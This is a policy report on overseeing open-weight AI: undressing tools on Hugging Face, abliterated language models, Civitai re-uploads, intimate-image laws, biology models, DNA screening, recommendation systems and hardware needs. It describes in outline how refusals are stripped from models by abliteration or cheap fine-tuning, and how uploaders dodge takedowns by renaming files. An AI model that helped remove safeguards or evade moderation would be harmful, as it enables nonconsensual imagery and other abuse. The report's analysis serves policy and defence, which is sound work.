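Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a whole model on the site opens a public discussion, where other developers can see and answer the complaint. This works badly for a woman who has found a model of herself, because her report would draw attention to it, but she can email the safety team instead.

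### What AI Forensics found on Hugging Face

Hugging Face also hosts *Spaces*, demonstrations that let visitors run a model in a browser. Many run on Hugging Face's own hardware, so the company runs models as well as offering them for download. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested Spaces on behalf of AI Forensics, a European nonprofit.

The researchers first collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories on 25 June, and used a language model to read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% checked the output for explicit content, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. The researchers then gave the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces an AI-generated photo of a woman and a plain six-word request to make her topless, and seven did so.

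To find out what people ask for, the researchers put up their own image-editing Spaces. Visitors could submit a picture and a request but always got an error message. In a week the Spaces collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages.

| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 790 |
| Undressing or sexualising the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
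| The same, where that person was a woman | 95% of the row above | 620 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 50 |

The first test may have missed some safeguards, since a filter inside the model or in an outside service would not appear in a Space's code. The 3% figure counts filters that the creators of Spaces had added, not Spaces that Hugging Face removed, though The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* (2026) treats it as the rate at which Hugging Face enforces its own policy. The second test covered the nine most prominent models, so its result can't be applied to every image editor on the site.

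In the third test, the researchers logged no accounts or internet addresses, to protect users' privacy, so they can't tell how many people sent the 1,081 requests. Someone who got an error and tried new wording would count more than once. Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they didn't advertise the Spaces for sexual use, but repeated attempts could have pushed it up. The evidence is still strong enough to act on, because popular models could undress people, most Spaces built around them had no filters, and users sent hundreds of requests in one week trying to use them that way.

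### Can Hugging Face test its own demonstrations?

Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the adoption of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Maggie Hassan asked the company to explain those technical limits by 20 August. She also asked how many such tools it had found and removed, and how a victim could report one.

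AI Forensics answered the technical claim with a prototype. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) describes a program that tests whether a Space can produce nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII). The program submits a picture to the Space, compares the faces in the submitted and returned pictures, and checks the returned one for sexual content. If the face is the same and the new picture is sexual, the Space can undress people.

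The program needs a way to submit requests automatically. Gradio, a common toolkit for building demonstrations, provides one, and 83% of the 55 "trending" image-editing Spaces used it. The prototype found several Spaces that could undress people in images.

Bouchaud and Faddoul acknowledge that the face comparison depends on an arbitrary threshold. The method also misses Spaces that produce a celebrity's face without an uploaded picture, and degrading images in which the person stays dressed. Someone could change a model after it passes the test, so Hugging Face would have to repeat the test without warning.

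Hugging Face could test the most popular Spaces and shut down those that fail, even if, as it says, it can't filter everything that passes through other people's code. It could also refuse to provide hardware for image editors that can't be tested automatically. Neither measure would affect someone who downloads the model and runs it on their own computer.

### Counting models that no longer refuse

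Language models raise a similar problem when someone removes their refusals. One method, *abliteration*, finds the pattern inside a model that leads it to refuse and edits the weights to suppress that pattern.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored", "abliterated" and "jailbreak", and analysed 8,608 repositories of language models. The researchers then gave 20 altered models and some unaltered ones unsafe requests, on subjects such as election disinformation and instructions for crimes. The unaltered models complied with 19.2% of requests on average, and the altered ones with 80.0%. Some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as ones with 70 billion.

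The total of 8,608 is a rough guide to the number of dangerous models. The search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", which also describe harmless models, and the researchers tested only 20 models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a later count, for July 2026, of more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" (the name of a popular tool for removing refusals). The lower number doesn't show a decline, because this count used fewer terms.

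More than half of the altered models in the 2025 study came in a file format designed for home computers. Inference platforms rarely offered the altered models. In October 2025, one of the 529 models on OpenRouter was uncensored. The company that runs the download site may therefore be the only one involved in getting the altered weights to the user.

The top 5% of uploaders accounted for more than 60% of downloads, so Hugging Face could remove most of the supply, at least for a while, by closing a few hundred accounts. But other people could replace the models cheaply. The study cites a team that removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Takedowns would mainly affect people who can download a finished model but can't make one.

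Hugging Face bans models designed for hacking or malicious code, and it has to decide whether an abliterated model falls under that ban. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 marketed as "abliterated for offensive cyber". It left up another abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same uploader, who claims that the model refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. It also left up other uploaders' models, including one whose creators claim to have tested it by generating working ransomware. The company didn't explain to Stokel-Walker why it removed one model and not the others.

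If sites remove models based on their names, uploaders will choose names that avoid removal. A more useful rule would also consider what the original model can do. Removing a small storytelling model's refusals adds little danger, but removing GLM-5.3's adds more. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and that, once its safeguards were removed, it complied with every request in a separate set of harmful ones.

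### Civitai and the 5,000 re-uploaded models

Civitai specialises in models that make images. Many are *LoRAs* (low-rank adaptations), small add-on files that fine-tune an image model to draw a particular person or style. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai and the rest on Hugging Face. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the models depicted women.

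Civitai's suppliers had forced changes before. OctoML, which supplied the computing power for Civitai's image generator, began blocking nude images after an investigation by the news site 404 Media, according to the site's article *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. The filter applied only to images made on OctoML's machines, so it did not affect downloaded models.

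Pressure from payment processors, the companies that handle card payments, led Civitai to adopt a wider ban. In May 2025 it announced that it would ban models of real people, and gave uploaders a short period before removing them. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of these models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

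Users had already begun to organise on the chat service Discord to save the models, and the announcement sped up their work. They shared software that copied files from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches. More than 5,000 of the deleted models reappeared on Hugging Face under names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching the site for a celebrity's name would not find them. The users built a separate search site, where a visitor enters the name or old address of a deleted model and gets sample pictures and a link to the copy.

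The search site also accepts a SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that is the same for every exact copy of a file. Wagner and Cetinic's list included the hash of each deleted model. Hugging Face could have used those hashes to find exact copies among its own files, whatever their names. An uploader can change the hash by altering one number in the file, but many people who save files in bulk may not bother.

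Hugging Face acted slowly. The models were still up more than a week after 404 Media's report, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* from Transformer, a news site about AI. The company told Transformer that its team was always looking for content that broke its rules, and encouraged people to report such content. After the journalists sent a list of links, Hugging Face removed some of the models but left others, and it didn't ban the most prolific uploaders. A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that one user had uploaded more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of named public figures. Most of the uploaders from the earlier investigation still had accounts, though some or all of their files were gone.

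### Payment processors and regulators as enforcers

Payment processors got Civitai to delete 50,000 models without a new law or a court order. They have this power because a site that loses card payments may lose most of its income. But it depends on how a site earns money, so it does not work on a free file-sharing network. The Civitai files moved to a company with a different business.

Payment processors also have different aims from a safety regulator. 404 Media reports that they didn't want to be associated with nonconsensual pornography. Their concern for their reputation happened to protect the people depicted too, but the same commercial interest could lead them to press for the removal of lawful material. A person whose model is removed for this reason has no obvious way to appeal to the processor.

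Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, warned Hugging Face that Australians had used models from the site to make child sexual exploitation material, including images of real children. Hugging Face responded by adding the duty on uploaders to its terms. If the company learns that someone has broken this rule and does nothing, it risks penalties of up to A$49.5 million. eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025) also treats a "model distribution platform" as a separate kind of service, so the regulator doesn't have to argue that a download site is a social network or a search engine.

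The new duty gives Hugging Face a continuing legal reason to act, and it applies to both large and small sites. But it covers only child exploitation and pro-terror material, so it excludes fake nudes of adults. A site that avoids looking for violations also may not learn of them.

### What counts as success when copies survive

Some copies of a model will survive any takedown, so success is better measured by how many people still get the model and how much effort it takes them.

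The 5,000 copies on Hugging Face were about a tenth of the 50,000 models that Civitai deleted. Downloads may have fallen by less than nine-tenths, because the archivists were still adding files and may have saved the most popular ones first. The 15 million downloads before the ban averaged about 500,000 a month. As an illustration, the ban would have cut downloads by 90% if the copies on Hugging Face attracted 50,000 a month, but by only 20% if they attracted 400,000. A real evaluation would need the download counts from before and after the ban.

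The ban also covered only one way of causing the harm. Recognisable people accounted for 3.6% of the requests AI Forensics collected. Most requests concerned people who were not public figures, and deleting every celebrity LoRA would not have stopped those requests because users needed only a photograph and a general image editor.

Another result suggests that a few companies could still make a difference. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that a disproportionate share of sexual AI video came from a small number of models, including variants of Wan 2, which spread mainly through a few sites such as Civitai. If those sites compared hashes and removed the same files at about the same time, users would have fewer easy places to download them. The sites would need to remove the files without warning, since Civitai's notice period gave people time to save the models.

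### What EU platform law requires

Gorwa and Veale described download sites as falling between the EU's platform laws and its AI laws, which is partly right. The Digital Services Act applies to companies that store and publish users' files, including models, but its main duties concern illegal content, and many harmful models are legal to share.

The Act requires Hugging Face and similar sites to:

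- give people a way to report illegal content, and deal with the reports promptly
- tell uploaders why they removed a file
- let users challenge a decision, first with the site and then before a certified dispute body
- suspend accounts that frequently post obviously illegal content.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a site that knows it hosts illegal content and leaves it up can lose its protection from liability. The Act bars governments from imposing a general duty to search everything users upload. Small companies are exempt from the duties on appeals and suspensions. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce wider risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to minors. Hugging Face, with 18 million users worldwide, is probably well below that threshold, although visitors without accounts also count toward it.

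For most models, the difficult question is whether the file itself is illegal. A LoRA can be lawful to distribute in a country where the fake nudes it produces are illegal. The EU's ban on AI systems for undressing people, which was due to take effect on 2 December 2026, should make the law clearer for some models.

After the AI Forensics report, France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred Hugging Face to the European Commission, to Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content, and to Arcom, the media regulator, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). Arcom also enforces the Digital Services Act in France, where Hugging Face has part of its business.

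### Over-removal, research and political requests

Defenders of open-source AI object that Hugging Face neither builds nor sells undressing tools. They argue that holding it responsible for what users do would also make GitHub and every cloud provider responsible, and that safeguards belong in the model and the law. This is a good reason not to blame a site for a harmful file its operators don't know about, but it is a much weaker defence once someone has sent them a link to the file, or when the site supplies the computer that generates the image.

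Automatic removal risks deleting harmless models. If a scanner wrongly flagged 0.5% of 3 million models, it would flag 15,000 harmless ones, more than twice the number tagged as having no safeguards in July. Sites could use scanners to choose models for testing or human review, and automatically delete only exact copies of files they have already judged harmful. They would need to check even the list from Civitai first, because the copies on Hugging Face included two models of Vladimir Putin that people might use for satire.

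Researchers also need altered models. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops the Heretic tool, argues that removing refusals just "turns a model into an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt torn. A security researcher might use such a model to test defences against malware, and a safety researcher might use one to measure what an attacker could do. Gated access suits these cases if the site approves the applicants itself. On Hugging Face, people who want the remaining abliterated GLM-5.3 from the October case only have to click to accept conditions, which won't stop a criminal.

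Political requests are harder to handle because the person asking may be powerful and the model may be legal. Hugging Face removed the Xi Jinping singing model mentioned earlier and at least one other like it, but left up similar models of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. The removals came to light weeks after the company confirmed that China had blocked its site. This doesn't prove that China requested the removals, since staff may not have noticed the Biden models. If Hugging Face published each removal with the rule it applied and any government that requested it, outsiders could tell political pressure from inconsistent moderation. The EU's statement of reasons goes to the uploader, who may be the only person outside the company to learn why a model was removed.

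## Overseeing image, biology and recommendation models

Compute thresholds, refusal training and text filters were made with language models in mind, and they suit other kinds of model badly. Many image models fall below the thresholds. Stable Diffusion, a 2022 model behind many early open image tools, took about 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia A100s, an older chip than the H100. At 40% of the A100's peak of 312 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second, that comes to

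150,000 × 3,600 × (3.12×10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 6.7×10²² FLOP

This is less than the EU's lowest threshold, 10²³.

A chatbot can decline a request in words, but an image model produces a picture unless its training left it unable to or someone has added a separate filter. A protein design model may take a molecule's shape and return a string of letters that stand for amino acids. A filter trained on English sentences can't judge the shape or the string, and a recommendation system doesn't receive a request that a filter could check.

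| Kind of model | What it produces | Where the harm appears | Who outside the developer can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Text, code and an agent's actions | In the answer, or in what someone does with it | The inference platform |
| Image and video | Pictures and clips | When someone makes or shares one | App stores, social networks, police |
| Biological design | Sequences and structures of molecules | Only after someone makes the molecule in a laboratory | The company that sells the DNA |
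| Recommendation | A ranking of posts or products | Across many views by many people | Regulators and courts |

### Laws on generated intimate images

*Undressing apps* turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. Lawmakers have tried to stop them by targeting the published picture, the app, the tool behind it and its users.

| Law | What it acts on | Who has to comply | Status in December 2026 |
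|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | The published picture | People who post, and sites that host users' posts | In force, with the removal duty since May 2026 |
| EU AI Act, new ban | The AI system and its use | Companies that offer the system or use it professionally | In force since 2 December |
| UK offence of creating or requesting an image | The making of the picture | The user | In force since early 2026 |
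| UK offence of making or supplying a tool | Programs, files and services | Makers, suppliers and, once they know, hosts | In force since 29 June |

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of someone without consent, and it covers realistic fakes as well as photographs. Sites must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), a reprint of advice from the Federal Trade Commission, adds that sites must also remove copies. Victims can complain to the agency if a site misses the deadline, according to the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May.

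The 48 hours begin only when the victim finds and reports the picture, which may be long after her classmates saw it. The removal duty also covers pictures but not models, so a download site could delete every fake nude from its pages and still host the LoRA that produced them.

### What the EU ban covers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act. A company may not offer an AI system in the EU if either of these is true:

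- The system's purpose is to make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent.
- Users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical modification, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. They have to match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the risk. The ban has no compute threshold, so it applies to small image models as well as large ones. A general image editor that has no filter and undresses people on request, as several did in the AI Forensics test, seems to fit the second description.

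The ban's effect on a bare file of weights is less clear, because the AI Act distinguishes between a model and the system built around it. Before the ban took effect, The Next Web objected that banning an app leaves the underlying model online. The regulation mentions open-source releases, but only as a factor in deciding which corrections are reasonable after someone gets around the safeguards. It also leaves open whether adding a LoRA counts as significant technical modification. Adding one can take a few clicks, so a regulator could reasonably decide that it doesn't.

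The ban doesn't cover realistic pictures of partly undressed adults if no intimate parts are visible. The scandal that led to it involved Grok users putting real people into bathing suits, and many of those pictures would still be legal under the ban, though other laws may apply. The ban also mostly doesn't apply to private individuals, because the AI Act's duties for users don't extend to personal, non-professional activity. A teenager at home who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photo is therefore a matter for national criminal law.

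Fines are capped at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). An undressing site with €2 million in turnover therefore risks a fine of at most €140,000. It may pay less in practice, because the main enforcers are national market surveillance authorities (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*) and many such sites have no office in the EU.

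Nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still online on the afternoon the EU's ban began, and the tenth, a site under Estonian law, appeared to have gone. The think tank Agora Digitale Transformation counted them for Green members of the European Parliament, as reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. One afternoon is too short to judge enforcement, but the operators had been able to read the ban's final text since July. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep undressing tools from spreading. Those companies can remove an app or its advertisements even when nobody can find its owner.

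From 2 December, older image generators also had to mark their output as AI-generated in a form that software can read. Marking helps social networks recognise fakes, but someone who runs an open-weight model at home can often switch it off.

### The British offence and the American dispute

Britain's law on tools is broader than the EU's. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, making, adapting, supplying or offering a "thing" for generating fake intimate images is an offence punishable by up to three years in prison. A thing can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", which seems to include a LoRA. The test is whether a reasonable person, knowing all the circumstances, would think that the defendant made or supplied it for that use. Renaming a file "Test model" is therefore unlikely to help an uploader who has described in chat messages what it does.

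A developer has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent images of people who hadn't consented. A host commits no offence if it didn't know about the tool when the user uploaded it and removes it promptly after finding out. Victims and journalists can therefore report a tool to force its host to decide whether to remove it. This will be harder with a foreign site. The Act covers what British nationals and companies do abroad, but it is less clear whether it covers an American company that stores the file in the United States.

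The Act provides defences for police work, the intelligence agencies and people who help Ofcom, the online safety regulator, but none specifically for independent researchers. Someone who builds an undressing model to test a detector would have to argue that the work was crime prevention or that the precautions were sufficient.

A separate offence covers tools that generate child abuse images, including possession of them, and carries up to five years in prison, according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), by the law firm Wiggin, reports that creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult had already become a crime earlier in the year, after the Grok scandal. That offence covers someone who runs a model at home, but the police will usually learn of it only if the image is shared or leaked.

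There is little evidence yet of how well the British laws work. The Home Office published its guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October, more than three months after the offence took effect. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against intimate images and deepfakes.

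In the United States, a ban on tools can be challenged as unconstitutional. Minnesota passed one, and xAI sued in July to block it. Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology site Techdirt, has no sympathy for undressing apps or Grok but considers the Minnesota law far too broad and "pretty clearly unconstitutional". The EU's drafters tried to avoid this kind of objection by limiting their ban to realistic images of identifiable people who haven't consented, and by asking developers of general tools only for reasonable safeguards. An American state could copy those limits, though a court might still find that its law restricts too much lawful speech.

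### What biological design models do

Biological design models learn patterns from data on molecules and genes. One model might propose a new protein that attaches to a given target, such as a site on a protein that causes disease. Others propose small molecules for drugs, suggest changes to genes, or predict whether a virus will resist a treatment. Some of these abilities could also help someone create a more dangerous pathogen or toxin.

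President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for most models but 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences, because a specialised model can be very capable in its own field with comparatively little compute. Reported training runs for biology models range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, so none would have reached the general threshold.

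Evo 2, a model of DNA from the nonprofit Arc Institute, shows what the revocation changed. It has 40 billion parameters and trained on roughly 9 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × (40×10⁹) × (9×10¹²) ≈ 2.2×10²⁴ FLOP

or more than 20 times the revoked threshold. Evo 2 is also over the EU's 10²³ threshold, but it writes DNA sequences, not language, pictures or video, so it fails the other half of the Commission's usual test for a general-purpose model. It is far below the thresholds in California and New York.

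Even a threshold of 10²³ FLOP would catch few biology models. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and a model with 3 billion would need about 5.6 trillion tokens of training data to reach the threshold. According to Epoch AI, the largest general protein models use about ten times as much training compute as the largest specialised ones. A compute threshold therefore tends to catch the general models even when a specialised one is more worrying. Epoch thinks a shortage of good data limits progress in this field more than a shortage of compute does. If so, a rule based on the contents of the training data would probably work better than one based on FLOP.

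Researchers disagree about how urgent the danger is. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2025) reviewed the evidence on chatbots and biological tools, judged much of it speculative or methodologically weak, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. The models have improved since. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that AI had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the viruses worked. The researchers also needed a laboratory and considerable expertise, which supports Peppin et al.'s point that a design is only one step towards a weapon.

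### How many have safeguards?

Epoch AI catalogued 1,196 biology models released since September 2024, including the leading labs' language models. Only 3.2% had any documented safeguard, and 2.5% had a documented pre-release risk assessment. An earlier Epoch survey of about 375 models also found safeguards on 3%.

The leading labs account for more than half of the models with safeguards. Epoch's percentages work out to about 38 such models, 21 of them frontier language models. Of the other 17, which are 1.4% of the biology-specific models, 11 used safety techniques after training, six filtered their training data and only one filtered requests or outputs. (A model can use more than one method.)

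Epoch used AI to extract most of this information from scientific papers. People checked every model the AI listed as having safeguards, but not every model it listed as having none, so the true share may be slightly higher than 3.2%. A bigger problem with the figure is that many of the models without safeguards may not need them. The count includes a tool that predicts whether a drug will dissolve as well as one that analyses viruses.

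RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, addressed this problem in their 2025 *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* by rating each tool's potential for misuse. They assessed 57 of the most capable tools and put 13 (23%) in the highest category. Eight of those 13 were fully open. These figures are a better reason for concern than Epoch's because they cover the tools for which a safeguard would matter most.

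### Leaving out data and limiting access

The developers of Evo 2 and of the open-weight version of ESM3, a protein model, left certain data on viruses and other pathogens out of training. This costs little and needs no cooperation from whoever runs the model later. But Epoch warns that someone with the weights and suitable data can restore the missing ability by fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models resisted a good deal of such training, but that result concerned written knowledge and may not apply to models of DNA. Filtering can also hinder vaccine researchers, who may need a model trained on data about the pathogen they are trying to stop.

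Filtering the training data of a widely used base model could affect the many models built on it. Epoch's database includes 253 fine-tunes, about a fifth of its models, and 58 of them build on a single family of protein models, ESM-2. A developer could filter the training data for a successor to ESM-2.

Another option is *managed access*, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and approves each user. The developer can check that an applicant works for a real laboratory, keep records, and compare the model's outputs with known dangerous sequences. EvolutionaryScale, the company behind ESM3, published the weights of a small version and kept the largest on its own service. Few others do anything similar, and 3.8% of the models in Epoch's database are available only through a programming interface (API) that the developer controls. One drawback of managed access is that drug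 companies may refuse to send an outsider the sequence of an unreleased product.

Universities produce most of the publicly documented biology models, and a research group with no security staff can't be expected to vet users around the clock. Funders and journals are better placed to act. A funder could require a risk assessment before a group publishes weights and pay for a shared service that handles access for many groups.

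### Screening DNA orders

A design on a computer can't infect anyone, and testing it normally requires physical DNA, which most laboratories order from specialist companies. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, a specialist reviews the order and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it. This can stop a dangerous order whichever model produced the design, even if it was an altered model running on a private machine.

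The American rules on DNA screening work through research funding. Under a 2024 White House framework, scientists with federal life-science grants had to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened sequences and customers, reported suspicious orders and kept records. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and make screening verifiable. The office missed that deadline, so a laboratory should confirm the current terms with its funder. The British government's screening guidance, from October 2024, is voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory checks in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act.

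None of these three measures requires an American company without federal research money to use a supplier that screens. Someone with bad intentions would look for the supplier with the weakest checks, a displacement problem that cloud providers also face. Screening software also has to keep up with AI design models. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that some commercial tools missed sequences that AI had redesigned. The researchers worked with suppliers on an update that catches most of those sequences.

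Compulsory screening of DNA orders would still be worth introducing before most other biological safeguards. There are far fewer DNA suppliers than biology models, and suppliers already handle every order and can refuse one without anyone having to recall a model. A national rule would also remove the cost advantage that companies gain by skipping the checks.

### Recommendation systems and platform law

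Meta's recommendation systems use roughly half of its working chips. The rules on general-purpose models don't apply to a system that only ranks posts, so any outside oversight has to come from laws on online platforms, mainly the EU's Digital Services Act.

The risk assessments that this Act requires of the largest platforms are yearly and cover their recommendations. These platforms also have other duties:

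- They pay for a yearly independent audit.
- They explain the main factors behind their recommendations and offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling the user.
- They give approved researchers access to data, including some that isn't public.

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

Data access matters most, because the harm rarely comes from a single post. Suppose a platform shows ten million teenagers 300 posts a day each, and 0.1% of the posts promote extreme dieting. The average teenager sees one about every three days. But if the system sends half of those posts to the 1% of teenagers who linger on them, 100,000 teenagers see 15 a day. An auditor with data on individual feeds could find this concentration, which the platform-wide average hides, and then check whether the feed without profiling also produces it.

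Regulators have found more fault with platforms' transparency than with their recommendations. At the end of 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included denying researchers access to public data, according to *Sexualized images on X* by AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems. The nonprofit called the fine "somewhat hesitant" after such long-running violations. It also complains that Meta's official research tool has burdensome conditions, some of which make it harder to report harmful content. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had both made public data too difficult to access.

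In February 2026, the Commission provisionally found that three of TikTok's design features, endless scrolling, automatic playback and highly personalised recommendations, broke the Act by encouraging compulsive use. The company can reply to a preliminary finding before the Commission rules. The audits are a weaker check, since the platform chooses and pays the auditor.

American states have obtained far more money. In 2026, Meta agreed to a $17 billion settlement with 52 state and territorial attorneys general, who claimed that it had knowingly hooked children on Facebook and Instagram (Davy, 2026, *Meta's $17B Child Safety Deal Puts Heat On Congress To Act*). The settlement's requirements on young users' safety resemble laws that about half the states already have. Florida sued TikTok in June, alleging that the app is addictive (Law360, *Fla. AG Sues TikTok Over Minors' Access, 'Unsafe'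 Content*). A settlement doesn't establish what Meta's system did, and a lawsuit comes years after the harm, but $17 billion is enough to change what a company considers worth checking in advance.

### Which approaches could carry over

Image generation has no close equivalent to DNA screening, because a home computer can make and display a picture without a supplier. App stores and payment companies can make undressing apps harder to find and less profitable, but people can use a downloaded model without going through either.

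Filtering training data is only a partial safeguard for image models. In 2022, Stability AI removed most nudity from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, but it loosened the filter in the next version after users complained. People can also train a LoRA, a small add-on that teaches an image model what it lacks. Filtering therefore works better against casual misuse than against a community that shares its add-ons.

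The EU's test for image systems could suit some language models better than a compute threshold does. The test depends on what a system foreseeably produces and whether its safeguards are adequate, so a small fine-tune that writes ransomware on request would fail it. A regulator can check an image editor by submitting a test picture, and a coding model by giving it tasks in a sealed environment. But it can't safely make what a biology model designs, so it would have to rely on harmless substitutes and expert judgement.

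Platform law is most useful for overseeing inference platforms and companion apps, where harm can also build up over many conversations that each look harmless. A regulator could require the larger ones to assess their risks, report how often they suspend abusive accounts, and give approved researchers access. Those researchers could then compare platforms' responses to harmful requests without breaking the terms of service.

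## When no company hosts the model

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own chips doesn't need a cloud provider or an inference platform. The site that hosts the weights may have a record of the download, but no outside company sees the prompts or the answers. The harm this person could do depends partly on their hardware, because the most capable open-weight models are too big for most computers.

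### What private chips can run

The sizes in this table are examples. The training figures use the same chip speed and efficiency as the cloud bill earlier.

| Hardware | Example | What it could run | What it could train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company or university cluster | 64 H100s | Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models | 6.6×10²² FLOP in a month, equal to 66 of the start-up's fine-tunes |
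| State facility | 10,000 H100s | Many copies of any open-weight model | 3.1×10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk |
| Peer-to-peer network | 32 home graphics cards with 24 GB each | GLM-5.3, very slowly | Mainly small models |
| Personal machine | One 24 GB card, a sixth as fast as an H100 | A compressed model with 35 billion parameters | One of the start-up's fine-tunes in about six months |

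*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Large companies and universities can afford that many. Their administrators usually know who uses the chips and for how long, and they could also inspect users' files, which cloud providers promise not to do. But the rules on cloud customers don't cover an organisation's own staff, so each organisation decides whether to check what its staff do with the chips.

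States can build much larger facilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and code. Military facilities disclose far less, and some governments avoid depending on suppliers. Commey reports that an American memorandum of June 2026 lets national security agencies adapt open models when commercial access doesn't suit a mission. The agencies must also make sure no vendor can disable their mission systems.

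In a peer-to-peer network, people pool their chips over the internet. Thirty-two home graphics cards could hold GLM-5.3 if each stored a slice of it, but every token would have to pass through all 32 machines in turn. If each machine took 50 milliseconds, a token would take 1.6 seconds and a 500-token answer more than 13 minutes. The network could work on many answers at once, so it would suit bulk jobs better than a hacking agent that has to wait for each reply.

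Training over home connections is harder because the machines must exchange their updates. A full set of updates for a 35-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, is 70 GB, which takes over an hour and a half to upload at 100 megabits a second. Some methods reduce the time spent on uploads by exchanging updates less often, so slow connections may not limit this kind of training for long.

### How much memory a model needs

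To run at a useful speed, a model's weights normally have to fit in memory. The amount they need is

memory in GB = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

GLM-5.3's files take up 756 GB. The model shares its base model with GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters according to the technology news site Forkast, so GLM-5.3's files use about eight bits per parameter. The table compares GLM-5.3 with a 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family.

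| Version | Weights | H100s needed (80 GB each) | Home cards needed (24 GB each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 as published | 756 GB | 10 | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 at four bits | About 372 GB | 5 | 16 |
| Smallest usable GLM-5.3 | 217 GB | 3 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B at 16 bits | 70 GB | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B at four bits | 17.5 GB | 1 | 1 |

The requirements are somewhat higher in practice, because the model also needs memory for the conversation. The smallest version of GLM-5.3 uses about 2.3 bits per parameter, and compression that heavy usually makes a model less accurate. The four-bit version would need 16 home graphics cards, which at 450 watts each would draw 7.2 kilowatts, more than a normal household socket can supply.

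The strongest models are therefore too large for most home computers, but there are already ways around this limit. A commenter on Hugging Face said four Nvidia Spark desktop computers could run GLM-5.2. Each has 128 GB of memory, so together they have enough for the four-bit version. Anyone without such machines can rent chips by the hour, though the cloud provider then knows who is paying.

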